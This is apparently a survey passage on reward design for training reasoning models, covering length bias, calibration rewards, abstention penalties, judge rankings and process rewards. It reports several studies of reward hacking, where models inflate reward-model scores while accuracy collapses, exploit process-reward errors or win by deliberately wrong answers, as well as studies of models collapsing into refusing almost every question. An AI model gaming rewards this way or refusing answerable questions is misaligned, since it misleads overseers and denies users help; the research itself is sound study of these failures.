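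The bias from dividing by response length may explain part of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which researchers had often taken as a sign of better reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes this division, and in its developers' tests the change stopped wrong responses from growing steadily longer. DAPO divides by the group's total number of tokens instead.

Nohara and colleagues found that the effect depends on the model. With the original formula, Qwen3-1.7B-Base trained unstably and its wrong responses became much longer than its correct ones, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained stably. The base model's responses to the same question varied more than twice as much in relative length as the distilled model's, so dividing by length produced much more uneven weights.

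### How length affects accuracy

To measure the trade-off, Nohara and colleagues trained three models with different length controls and penalty strengths, keeping the rest of the training the same. In many cases, accuracy rose with average response length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% when trained with the ALP length penalty, averaging about 6,600 tokens per response, and 19.5% when trained without a penalty, averaging over 12,000. The pattern also appeared in programming, and it held when computing time was equal and when evaluation allowed more tokens.

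The exceptions were Qwen3-1.7B, which did as well or slightly better without a penalty, and the 2025 AIME, on which the accuracy of both Qwen models kept rising with length. The best penalty strength varied between methods and models, so a trainer has to search for it.

As responses grew longer, the most common answer to each question was correct more often, even where average accuracy fell. The average fell because individual responses differed from the most common answer more often. The best reasoning length can therefore be longer for a user who samples many responses and takes the most common answer than for a user who takes the first response.

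The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared long and short responses from three Qwen3 models to the same questions. On questions the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, accuracy peaked near the typical length of a correct response. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. These results support ALP's strong penalty on easy questions, where shorter responses lost little accuracy, but give less support to its light penalty on the hardest questions, where extra tokens rarely helped.

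## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

Anyone who relies on a model's answer needs to know how likely it is to be right, but a binary reward does not reward the model for stating this accurately. A guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. Training therefore favours guessing, however small the chance of success.

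*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of GRPO with binary marks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using CRAG, a set of factual questions. Before training, the model answered 40.1% of the questions correctly and 44.5% wrongly, and declined to answer the other 15.4%. After training, it declined none. Correct answers rose to 42.8% and wrong ones to 57.2%, so most of the refusals had turned into errors.

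### A penalty for misjudged confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is

r = m − (q − m)²

where m is the verifier's mark, 1 or 0. The squared gap is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. A correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

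Let p be the probability that the answer is correct, given what the model can work out. The average reward is then

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the best confidence to state is the true probability. The expected reward is then p², so an answer more likely to be right always has a higher expected reward. Suppose a model could give one answer with a 50% chance of being right or another with a 30% chance. With honest confidence, the first earns 0.25 on average and the second 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in the first would lower its average reward to 0.09.

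Responses with the same mark can also earn different rewards if their stated confidences differ. Suppose the eight responses to the cube question, two correct and six wrong, had the confidences below. Each advantage is the response's reward minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation, as in RLCR.

| Response | Confidence | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (one) | 0.9 | +0.99 | +1.12 |
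| Correct (one) | 0.4 | +0.64 | +0.77 |
| Wrong (three) | 0.9 | −0.81 | −0.68 |
| Wrong (three) | 0.3 | −0.09 | +0.04 |

The cautious wrong responses get a slightly positive advantage, because the overconfident ones pull the mean below zero. The update therefore slightly reinforces their faulty geometry along with their caution. A group of only wrong responses also produces an update if their confidences differ, but that update mainly teaches the model to be less sure, since the reward doesn't measure which wrong answer came closest.

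### Penalties that make failure pay

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that stating the true probability gives the best average score. Not every proper scoring rule is safe to combine with a correctness reward. The logarithmic score adds ln q to the reward of a correct answer and ln(1 − q) to that of a wrong one. With honest confidence, the average reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

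At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong earns 0 if the model states zero confidence, so the model earns more by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The same is true for any p between 0 and about 0.65.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, give a simple test for rewards that already encourage a model to state its confidence honestly. Under such a reward, an answer that is more likely to be correct never has a lower expected reward if, at confidence close to zero, a correct answer receives at least as much as a wrong one. RLCR just passes, because both receive about 0. The logarithmic score fails, because the reward for a correct answer falls towards minus infinity. Doubling the Brier penalty also fails the test, because a correct answer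 then receives −1.

Damani and colleagues confirmed the problem in an artificial task, where the model saw up to five random draws from five options and had to predict the next. With the logarithmic score, it learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time. This made it perfectly calibrated but with zero accuracy, compared with 34.4% under RLCR. But on real questions, the logarithmic version of their method reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for RLCR.

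Tan and colleagues did find the problem on real questions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
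| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The double penalty reduced accuracy by more than half on hard questions but by only about a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. On the mathematics dataset DeepMath-103K, both the double penalty and the logarithmic penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero at every level, while RLCR scored one to two points below the correctness-only reward. Passing the test does not guarantee good results, however. A hybrid of the two penalties also passes the test but lost 13 to 20 points on DeepMath.

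A subtler weakness of RLCR is that it rewards improvement less on hard questions. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the average reward is p², where p is the probability of success. The slope is 2p, so the same small gain in p adds ten times as much reward at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.05. MaxRL does the opposite and puts more weight on hard questions. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note that RLCR's incentive to answer correctly disappears at p = 0. They recommend a reward above 1 for a correct answer. Their experiments use a reward of 2, which changes the slope to 1 + 2p.

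### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which tests reasoning across several paragraphs. They removed none, one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, so that some questions were nearly impossible. A second run used 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. The model generated 32 responses to each question.

The main measure was expected calibration error. To compute it, an evaluator sorts answers into ten bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. One baseline was a separate 7-billion-parameter classifier that predicted whether answers from the model trained with binary marks were correct.

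| Training data and method | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, binary reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, before training | 56.1% | 0.39 |
| Mathematics, binary reward | 72.9% | 0.26 |
| Mathematics, binary reward plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 |
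| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 |

On HotpotQA, the binary-reward model's calibration error equals its error rate because it gave almost every answer a confidence near 100%. That model was never trained to state a confidence, so the classifier is a fairer comparison for RLCR. RLCR did about as well as the classifier without needing a second large model. On mathematics, however, the classifier was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, it gave the right one the higher confidence 78% of the time, compared with 67% for RLCR.

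Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, RLCR's calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09, far below the binary-reward model's 0.37. Adding an analysis to the binary-reward model lowered its error only to 0.34. When choosing among several responses, weighting each vote by its confidence also gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

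The result holds for other models, with some variation. In Damani and colleagues' tests, RLCR cut the error from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on Qwen3-8B, and lost less than a point of accuracy on either. Tan and colleagues independently found that RLCR was well calibrated on mathematics with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach to confidence expressed during the reasoning as well as after the answer.

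### New kinds of question

Damani and colleagues also tested the HotpotQA-trained models on six datasets not used in training. Calibration error varied widely across these datasets, but averaged 0.21 for RLCR, compared with 0.46 after binary training and 0.40 before any training.

| Dataset | RLCR accuracy | Calibration error, binary | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.1% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
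| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 41.5% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 45.4% | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 60.8% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86.3% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3% | 0.09 | 0.30 |

RLCR's error was largest on the hardest and easiest datasets. Its error of 0.34 on the hardest, where accuracy was 12%, must come mostly from overconfidence, and its error of 0.30 on the easiest, where accuracy was 91%, must come mostly from underconfidence. The model seems to have adjusted its confidence in the right direction but kept it too close to the middling success rates of its training questions. The binary model's low error on CommonsenseQA is a coincidence, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge, because the model is nearly certain of its answers and nine in ten answers on that dataset are right.

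On unfamiliar questions, RLCR's percentages are better than an ordinary model's but still not reliable at face value. Damani and colleagues also found that the model's confidences in competing answers to the same question often added up to more than 1. Its ranking of answers by confidence declined less. Averaged over the six datasets, a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one in 68% of random pairs, compared with 69% on HotpotQA.

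### Rewards for "I don't know"

A trainer can also let the model decline, and score this between a correct answer and a wrong one. With +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The threshold is 50% for λ = 1 and 91% for λ = 10.

Tan and colleagues show that RLCR's reward is exactly the average of such rewards over a random confidence threshold t, drawn with density 2(1 − t) so that low thresholds are more likely than high ones. For each t, the model answers only if its stated confidence exceeds t, and a wrong answer incurs the matching penalty, t/(1 − t). RLCR therefore trains the model for every threshold at once, while a fixed penalty λ trains it for only one.

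In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained separate models with different values of λ. The table shows how Qwen3.5-4B did on 2,538 of the harder MATH problems.

| λ in training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the errors while reducing correct answers by only one percentage point. The penalty of 10 is worthwhile only if errors really are that harmful. If each error subtracts 10 points, the λ = 10 model scores about +0.35 per problem, compared with −0.25 for the λ = 0 model.

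Wei and colleagues used λ = 1 with GRPO on factual questions. Without access to documents, the trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered an average of 20.5% of questions wrongly across four benchmarks, compared with 63.3% after binary training. It also answered fewer questions correctly, 31.0% compared with 36.7%.

#### When the model declines too much

These rewards can also teach a model to refuse every question. In a group with only wrong answers and refusals, GRPO gives the refusals a positive advantage even if they earn only slightly more than wrong answers. *KARL* (2026) found that such groups dominate early training on factual questions and can push the policy to refuse almost every time. The rewards in each group then become equal and learning stops. In Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments with logic puzzles, the λ = 10 model refused 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by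 step 300. The λ = 20 model ended up refusing all of them.

Che and colleagues trace the collapse to the model's willingness to answer, which is partly shared across questions. If answering everything loses points on average, training lowers this willingness even for questions the model can solve. Once the model rarely answers, it has few answers to learn from, and the KL penalty also pulls it less strongly towards the original model. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mix of easy and hard questions that met this condition, then tested it on 500 questions it could answer. Within ten steps, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008, although the model was still right at least 94% of the time when they forced it to answer. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the collapse didn't happen.

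GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also erase the chosen penalty. Suppose λ = 9 and seven of eight responses decline to answer. The eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 if it is wrong and +2.65 if it is correct, the same as with λ = 1. Training then favors answering when the chance of success is above 50%, instead of the intended 90%. Subtracting only the mean gives −7.88 and +0.88, which preserves the penalty.

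*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent collapse by setting the reward for declining each question to one minus the estimated success rate on that question, and lowering the reward if the model starts to decline too often. Che and colleagues instead require the model to give an answer and a confidence for every question during training, and apply a threshold only when the model is in use. In their tests, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered. But they read the confidence from the model's internal state with a small added predictor, so the results don't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

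Direct comparisons between the two approaches disagree. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with a reward for declining had a calibration error of 0.31 on HotpotQA, ten times that of RLCR, but the model had never learned to state its confidence. Mohamadi and colleagues compared decisions, letting an RLCR-style model answer only when its confidence was above the threshold for each λ. Their own models scored higher whenever errors carried a penalty, but each penalty needed a separate model. When they trained a single model with λ in the prompt, its rate of declining varied by only 8 percentage points across penalties, compared with 34 across the separate models.

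## Ranking answers that received the same mark

Stated confidence ranks responses with the same mark only by how sure the model was. To rank them by quality, a trainer can have another model evaluate them, either a trained reward model, like the one in *DeepSeekMath*, or a general language model acting as a judge. The judge may follow a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria.

Such scores are a poor replacement for the verifier. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 750 responses to mathematics problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The best rule-based verifier accepted 68% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted 92% of the correct answers at a low threshold, but also 46% of the wrong ones. When the researchers trained a policy on hard-to-check problems with only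 the reward model's scores, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100.

### How HERO combines the two

Tao and colleagues' method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the reward model only to compare responses that the verifier marked alike.

1. The verifier marks every response in a group, which divides the group into a correct set and a wrong set.
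2. The reward model scores every response.
3. Within each set, the trainer rescales the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result u.
4. A wrong response gets the reward −α + 2αu, and a correct one gets 1 − β + 2βu.
5. The trainer multiplies all the rewards for a question by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary.

With α = β = 0.05, wrong responses earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and correct ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so no reward model score can lift a wrong response above a correct one. In the group of eight responses to the cube question, the two correct ones would get GRPO advantages of +1.84 and +1.61 instead of +1.73 each. If the scores of the six wrong ones were evenly spaced, their advantages would range from −0.46 to −0.69 instead of −0.58 each.

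The weight in the last step is

w = w_min + (w_max − w_min) / (1 + exp(−κ(σ_q − σ̄)))

where σ_q is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores on the question, σ̄ is its running average over questions, and κ sets how sharply the weight changes. With the default limits of 0.5 and 2, a question with average variation gets a weight of 1.25. The idea is that a question has more to teach if its responses differ more in quality.

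Under standard GRPO, this weight should have almost no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any factor that all the rewards share. Tao and colleagues still report that it raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on four benchmarks with easily checked answers, and from 69.4% to 73.2% on HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 hard-to-check problems. Unless they trained without this division, these gains are probably due to chance. The larger gain amounts to about ten problems, each answered only once.

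### What HERO gained

In the main experiments, Qwen3-4B-Base had a short round of supervised training on its own correct solutions, then reinforcement learning on 2,000 problems with eight responses to each. The easy-to-check set contained problems where a sampled answer had passed the verifier, and the hard-to-check set contained problems where it had failed, so the second set may include problems that were simply difficult. GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check tests.

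| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4% | 58.3% | 62.0% |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6% | 57.1% | 66.3% |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1% | 47.4% | 56.8% |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1% | 56.1% | 58.8% |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% |

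HERO had the highest average in every row. On a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base, its averages were about two to six points above those of the better baseline. After training on easy-to-check problems, however, that model scored lower on HardVerify-Math with HERO (28.4%) than with the verifier baseline (31.6%).

Keeping the reward model's scores inside the two sets seems to matter. A plain weighted sum of the verifier's mark and the reward model's score reached at most 58.7% on the easy-to-check tests, about the same as the verifier alone. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with one ten times larger changed little.

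Most of the gain came from ranking wrong answers.

| Sets that the reward model ranks | Easy-to-check tests | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 59.4% | 62.2% |
| Correct only | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Wrong only | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Both | 62.0% | 73.2% |

One possible reason is that the verifier marks some correct answers as wrong. The reward model can then rank these above the answers that are actually wrong.

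Tao and colleagues also tested the reward model on responses from training. In the average group, it scored the correct response above the wrong one in 79% of pairs. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how well the model ranks responses that received the same mark, which is the only comparison HERO uses it for.

### Why the order of rewards is not enough

HERO's bounds are meant to keep the reward model's scores from overriding the verifier's marks, and they do so in groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. With eight responses in such a group and bounds of 0.05, every correct response earns more than the group mean and every wrong one earns less, whatever the reward model's scores.

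When all eight responses are correct, no failures lower the group's mean. If the reward model's scores are evenly spaced, the rewards run from 0.95 to 1.05 with a mean of 1, so four correct responses fall below the mean. GRPO then divides each reward's distance from the mean by the group's standard deviation, which gives the top response an advantage of +1.53 and the bottom one −1.53. The bottom response's penalty is more than two and a half times as large as that of a wrong response to the cube question.

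In an all-wrong group, the same calculation gives the top-ranked wrong answer +1.53, nearly as much as the +1.73 that a correct answer to the cube question gets. Changing α from 0.05 to 0.2 would make no difference, since the bound cancels as well. The rescaling in step 3 also discards information about how far apart the original scores were, so eight almost identical solutions get the same range of advantages as eight very different ones. HERO's question weights would correct for this if the division didn't cancel them.

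A negative advantage for a correct answer need not be a concern, because the advantages in the group add up to zero and the update mostly moves probability from some correct responses to others. This is useful if the judge ranks sound reasoning higher. If it instead rewards a confident tone or a tidy layout, the policy may learn these habits at the expense of accuracy on other questions.

All-wrong groups depend even more on the judge, because nothing else determines the direction of the update.

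### Ranking failed attempts by software agents

Failed attempts to repair software can differ greatly. One agent may find the faulty code and almost fix it, while another edits unrelated files. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the policy itself compare such attempts, so they don't need a separate reward model. They call the method Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR).

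1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task, and the project's tests mark each as a pass or a fail.
2. The trainer condenses each attempt to its commands and their results, leaving out the model's private reasoning.
3. The policy, now acting as judge, compares pairs of failed attempts. It chooses the one that made more progress towards the bug, gathered better evidence and made more sensible edits, and states whether its preference is slight, clear or strong.
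4. A Bradley–Terry model, which infers the strength of competitors from the results of their matches, turns these choices into one score per attempt.
5. The trainer standardises the scores, sets those near the average to zero and scales the rest to lie between −0.15 and 0.15.

If eight failed attempts have evenly spaced scores, their rewards are 0.15, 0.12, 0.03, 0, 0, −0.03, −0.12 and −0.15. A passing attempt still gets a reward of 1.

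BSR uses leave-one-out advantages without dividing by the standard deviation, so its bound still limits the advantages when every attempt fails. The best of eight failures gets at most +0.17, while the only success in a group gets +1. In a group with one success, the best failure can still get an advantage of +0.03. With two or more successes, every failure has a negative advantage.

The judge also sees the task's reference patch, a known repair that the policy never sees while working on the task, so the method is not pure self-assessment.

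Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on 4,578 tasks. They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software issues, and on 300 newer issues from SWE-bench-Live Lite.

| Model and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, BSR | Live, tests only | Live, BSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% | 7.1% | 8.7% |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
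| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% | 7.7% | 8.6% |

BSR also raised pass@3 in all six comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.3 points. The judging added 20% to the training time of the 14B model, but 270 steps with BSR gave a better result than 400 steps without it. The gains are small, and repeated evaluations of the same trained model don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

The researchers then varied which attempts the judge ranked, using the 14B model and SWE-bench Verified.

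| Attempts ranked | Average accuracy | Pass@3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Passing only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Passing and failed | 33.1% | 44.6% |
| Failed only (BSR) | 33.2% | 46.6% |
| None, with random rewards of the same size | 30.9% | 42.8% |

Random rewards didn't help, so the ranking itself seems to carry useful information. Ranking passing attempts as well as failed ones did not improve accuracy further and lowered pass@3 by two points, or ten tasks. Penalising some correct solutions may have made the policy less varied, though ten tasks is not much evidence.

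The judge's choices agreed only moderately with those of a separate model, Kimi K2.5, with an F1 score of about 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is full agreement), and agreement fell somewhat late in training.

### Ranking only the correct answers

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, instead rank only correct responses, because a response can give the correct answer even when its reasoning contradicts it. In one of their examples, the reasoning arrives at X = −11 but the final answer is given as 10, which the verifier accepts.

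A judge, gpt-oss-20b, reads all the correct responses to a question together and sorts them into tiers. Each response's score is the fraction of the others it beats, with a tie counting as half a win. The trainer subtracts the average score from each response's score and adds the result to the verifier's reward of 1. If the judge ranks A first, B and C tied for second, and D last, their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5.

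This range is so wide that correct answers can get negative advantages even in mixed groups. If seven of eight responses are correct and there are no ties, the group mean is 0.875, and the three lowest-ranked correct responses receive rewards below it.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on questions about images, with eight responses per question. They tested it on 2,500 questions from five benchmarks. The last column of the table counts a correct answer only if a judge found that the reasoning supported it.

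| Reward | Accuracy | Accuracy with consistent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Verifier only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Verifier plus a reward model for steps | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Verifier plus separate judge scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
| Verifier plus ranking of correct responses | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Verifier-only training raised accuracy by 4.6 points, but almost all of the gain came from answers that the accompanying reasoning didn't support. Ranking the correct responses fixed most of this problem and also raised accuracy, even though it gave some correct responses negative advantages.

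The judge's ranking was also more repeatable than its separate scores. When the researchers ran each method four times on the same responses, the average variance of the rewards was 0.016 for ranking and 0.026 for separate scores. Part of this difference may arise simply because ranking gives every wrong response the same reward in every run.

The results may differ from those of the software experiment because the judge had more to correct in the image task. Many correct answers in that task had a serious and visible flaw, so moving probability away from them was worthwhile. A software repair that passes a project's tests has fewer flaws for a judge to find, and preferring one such repair over another may mainly reduce variety.

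### Letting the verifier set the direction

The simplest way to limit the judge's influence in groups where every answer received the same mark is to subtract the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the bounds on the rewards also bound the advantages. A trainer can also leave either the passing or the failing attempts unranked, as BSR does with passing ones.

Another option is to change the baseline. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, never let it fall below the lowest reward that counts as correct:

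baseline = max(correctness threshold, group mean)

In an all-wrong group, every response is then below the baseline and gets a negative advantage. The judge can reduce the penalty for a better wrong answer but can't turn it into a reward, so the method prevents wrong answers from being reinforced. Once the group mean passes the threshold, correct responses compete with one another as before, and some can still be penalised. Garg and colleagues intend this competition as pressure towards better solutions.

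In tests where Qwen3-8B was trained to rate pairs of candidate solutions, CoRPO did better than GRPO on mathematics after training on code, and on code after training on mathematics.

The table shows what the best and worst of eight evenly ranked responses get under these treatments. The HERO rewards have bounds of 0.05, and the CoRPO threshold is set at 0.5 for illustration.

| Treatment | All wrong, best | All wrong, worst | All correct, best | All correct, worst |
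|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO rewards, GRPO | +1.53 | −1.53 | +1.53 | −1.53 |
| HERO rewards, mean subtraction only | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| HERO rewards, CoRPO baseline | −0.45 | −0.55 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| BSR | +0.17 | −0.17 | 0 | 0 |

The drawback of CoRPO's guarantee is that, on hard questions, the probability CoRPO takes from failures mostly goes to other wrong responses, as also happens with a fixed penalty for all-wrong groups.

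In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) train models to write proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. The sign of the advantage depends only on the verifier's mark, while other rewards, such as one for conciseness, affect only its size. A valid proof therefore never gets a negative advantage, however long it is.

However, Yan and colleagues say the sign rule applies when the share of correct proofs in a group is below a threshold. That would exclude all-correct groups, where correct answers most need protection. They report an 84% improvement on PutnamBench, the hardest of their three benchmarks, but the full method also resamples failed groups and makes extra updates on hard problems, so this figure doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

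### Rubrics and finer scores

A rubric makes a judge's preferences explicit. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, use rubrics written for individual questions to train models in medicine and science, where a good answer has to meet several requirements. In *Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025), a language model judges answers against rubrics that combine factual criteria, which cover intermediate and final results, with process criteria, which cover the logic.

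The similarly named *Rubric as Reward* tests a five-part rubric for logical reasoning. A program can check three of the criteria:

- whether the answer is correct
- whether the steps are valid according to Z3, an automatic logic solver
- whether the response has the required format

The other two need a judge, who decides whether the response makes use of the premises and whether the reasoning is complete.

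The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions and tested it on 166 hard questions from two logic datasets, FOLIO and ProntoQA. A rubric of machine-checked rewards gave the highest accuracy, 51.8%, which was 6.6 points above the baseline, a difference of only 11 questions. Training raised scores on the machine-checked criteria but lowered them on the judged criteria, and models with nearly the same accuracy differed considerably in reasoning quality.

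Splitting the checks into separate criteria also gave better results than combining them into one. *Rubric as Reward* concludes that the structure of a reward matters independently of its content. But GRPO receives one number per response, so splitting the checks can help only by changing how much each check contributes to that number.

Judges that give whole-number scores often produce ties, and when every answer in a group ties, the policy has nothing to learn from that group. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids most ties by averaging 20 possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. A judge that gives 60% to a score of 15 and 40% to a score of 16 thus produces 15.4 instead of 15.

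In one example, the judge compared two attempts at speeding up a database query, only one of which was correct. Over 100 runs, whole-number scores from 1 to 5 tied 88 times and favoured the correct attempt 12 times. Averaged scores on the 20-point scale never tied, and they favoured the correct attempt 77 times and the wrong one 23 times. Finer scores contain more information, but they turn some harmless ties into errors that training can reinforce. BSR does the opposite by setting scores near the average to zero.

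Kwok and colleagues also tried their scores as a reward, training Qwen3-8B on the MATH dataset using GRPO with 16 responses per problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the reasoning in pairs of responses, and the trainer standardised the resulting preference scores within each group, multiplied them by 0.1 and added them to the rewards for correctness and format. Across three runs, the policy needed on average about 10% fewer training steps to reach the same accuracy. If the trainer then divides the total reward by its standard deviation within the group, the factor of 0.1 limits the judge's influence only in groups where the other rewards vary, as with HERO's bounds.

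Running the judge may take more compute than is saved by cutting a tenth of the training steps. The comparison scheme needs at least about 30 comparisons to rank 16 responses, or about 1,900 for each training step of 64 problems.

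## Feedback on steps and feedback in words

Even when a judge ranks the responses, GRPO reinforces or discourages each response as a whole, including both its sound steps and its mistakes. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of a response caused the result.

*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem by having a language model judge each step of 1,000 mathematics solutions that Qwen3-8B wrote. In responses with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of these responses had at least one wrong step. In responses with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct. The second figure overstates how much good reasoning GRPO discourages, because the judge assumed that all earlier steps were correct. A valid deduction from a mistaken equation therefore counted as correct even though it could not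 lead to the answer.

### Scoring steps

A process reward scores the steps of a response, while an outcome reward scores only its final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the process reward as a sum of step scores and cites *Let's Verify Step by Step* as evidence that such scores can improve reasoning. *Let's Verify Step by Step* also released PRM800K, a large set of step labels.

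Human-written step labels, like those in PRM800K, are expensive. A cheaper method runs the model repeatedly from the end of each step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. Trainers can use either kind of label to train a process reward model, which then scores new steps. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such a model can be biased or badly calibrated, and that a policy can learn to exploit its errors. A program can check steps directly only if it has a specification of what they should contain.

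The trainer also has to turn step scores into advantages. Adding them into one number per response gives every token the same advantage, so the trainer must keep the scores separate to assign credit within a response. If the aim is to maximise the total of the step scores, the policy gradient credits each token with the scores from its own step onwards, because an early choice can cause a later mistake. For example, if four steps score +1, +1, −1 and −1, their tokens get 0, −1, −2 and −1 before subtracting a baseline. Crediting each step only with its own score is simpler, but the second step then gets no penalty for leading to the errors in the third and fourth.

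### Process and outcome rewards in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared the two kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-0.5B. They ran GRPO for 580 training steps on GSM8K's school word problems, with five responses per question. A program compared each step of a response with the calculations in the reference solution. The process reward was the share of steps that matched, with a penalty for responses more than 1.5 times as long as the reference.

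| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test questions |
|---|---|
| Process only | 63.7% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% |

The process reward probably led the outcome reward by ten points because it separated better failures from worse ones, as partial credit does. It also used the reference calculations, which give the trainer more information than the final answer alone. Better credit assignment within responses cannot explain the lead, because each response still received a single score.

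Palandye and colleagues suspect that conflicting signals explain why the 10% mixture did worse than outcome rewards alone. Nothing obvious in GRPO's arithmetic would explain the drop. When all five final answers are wrong, the factor of 0.1 cancels and the advantages equal those from process rewards. When some are right, the outcome reward dominates. Each setting was run only once, so the drop may be due to chance, and the ten-point lead also needs replication.

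Higher accuracy did not mean better reasoning. On a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of the process-only model's responses had valid reasoning, compared with 40% for the outcome-only model and 60% for the 90% mixture. The process-only model's responses also differed most from the reference in length, by an average of 6.5 steps. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that process rewards lead to more valid steps and more suitable lengths.

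### Rubric scores for individual steps

Xie and colleagues did assign credit within responses. Their method, Step-wise Rubrics as Rewards (SRaR), links each rubric item to the step it concerns.

1. GPT-5 solves each training problem several times, compares its correct and flawed solutions, and writes a rubric of necessary steps, common mistakes and especially good ideas.
2. The policy writes its responses in numbered steps.
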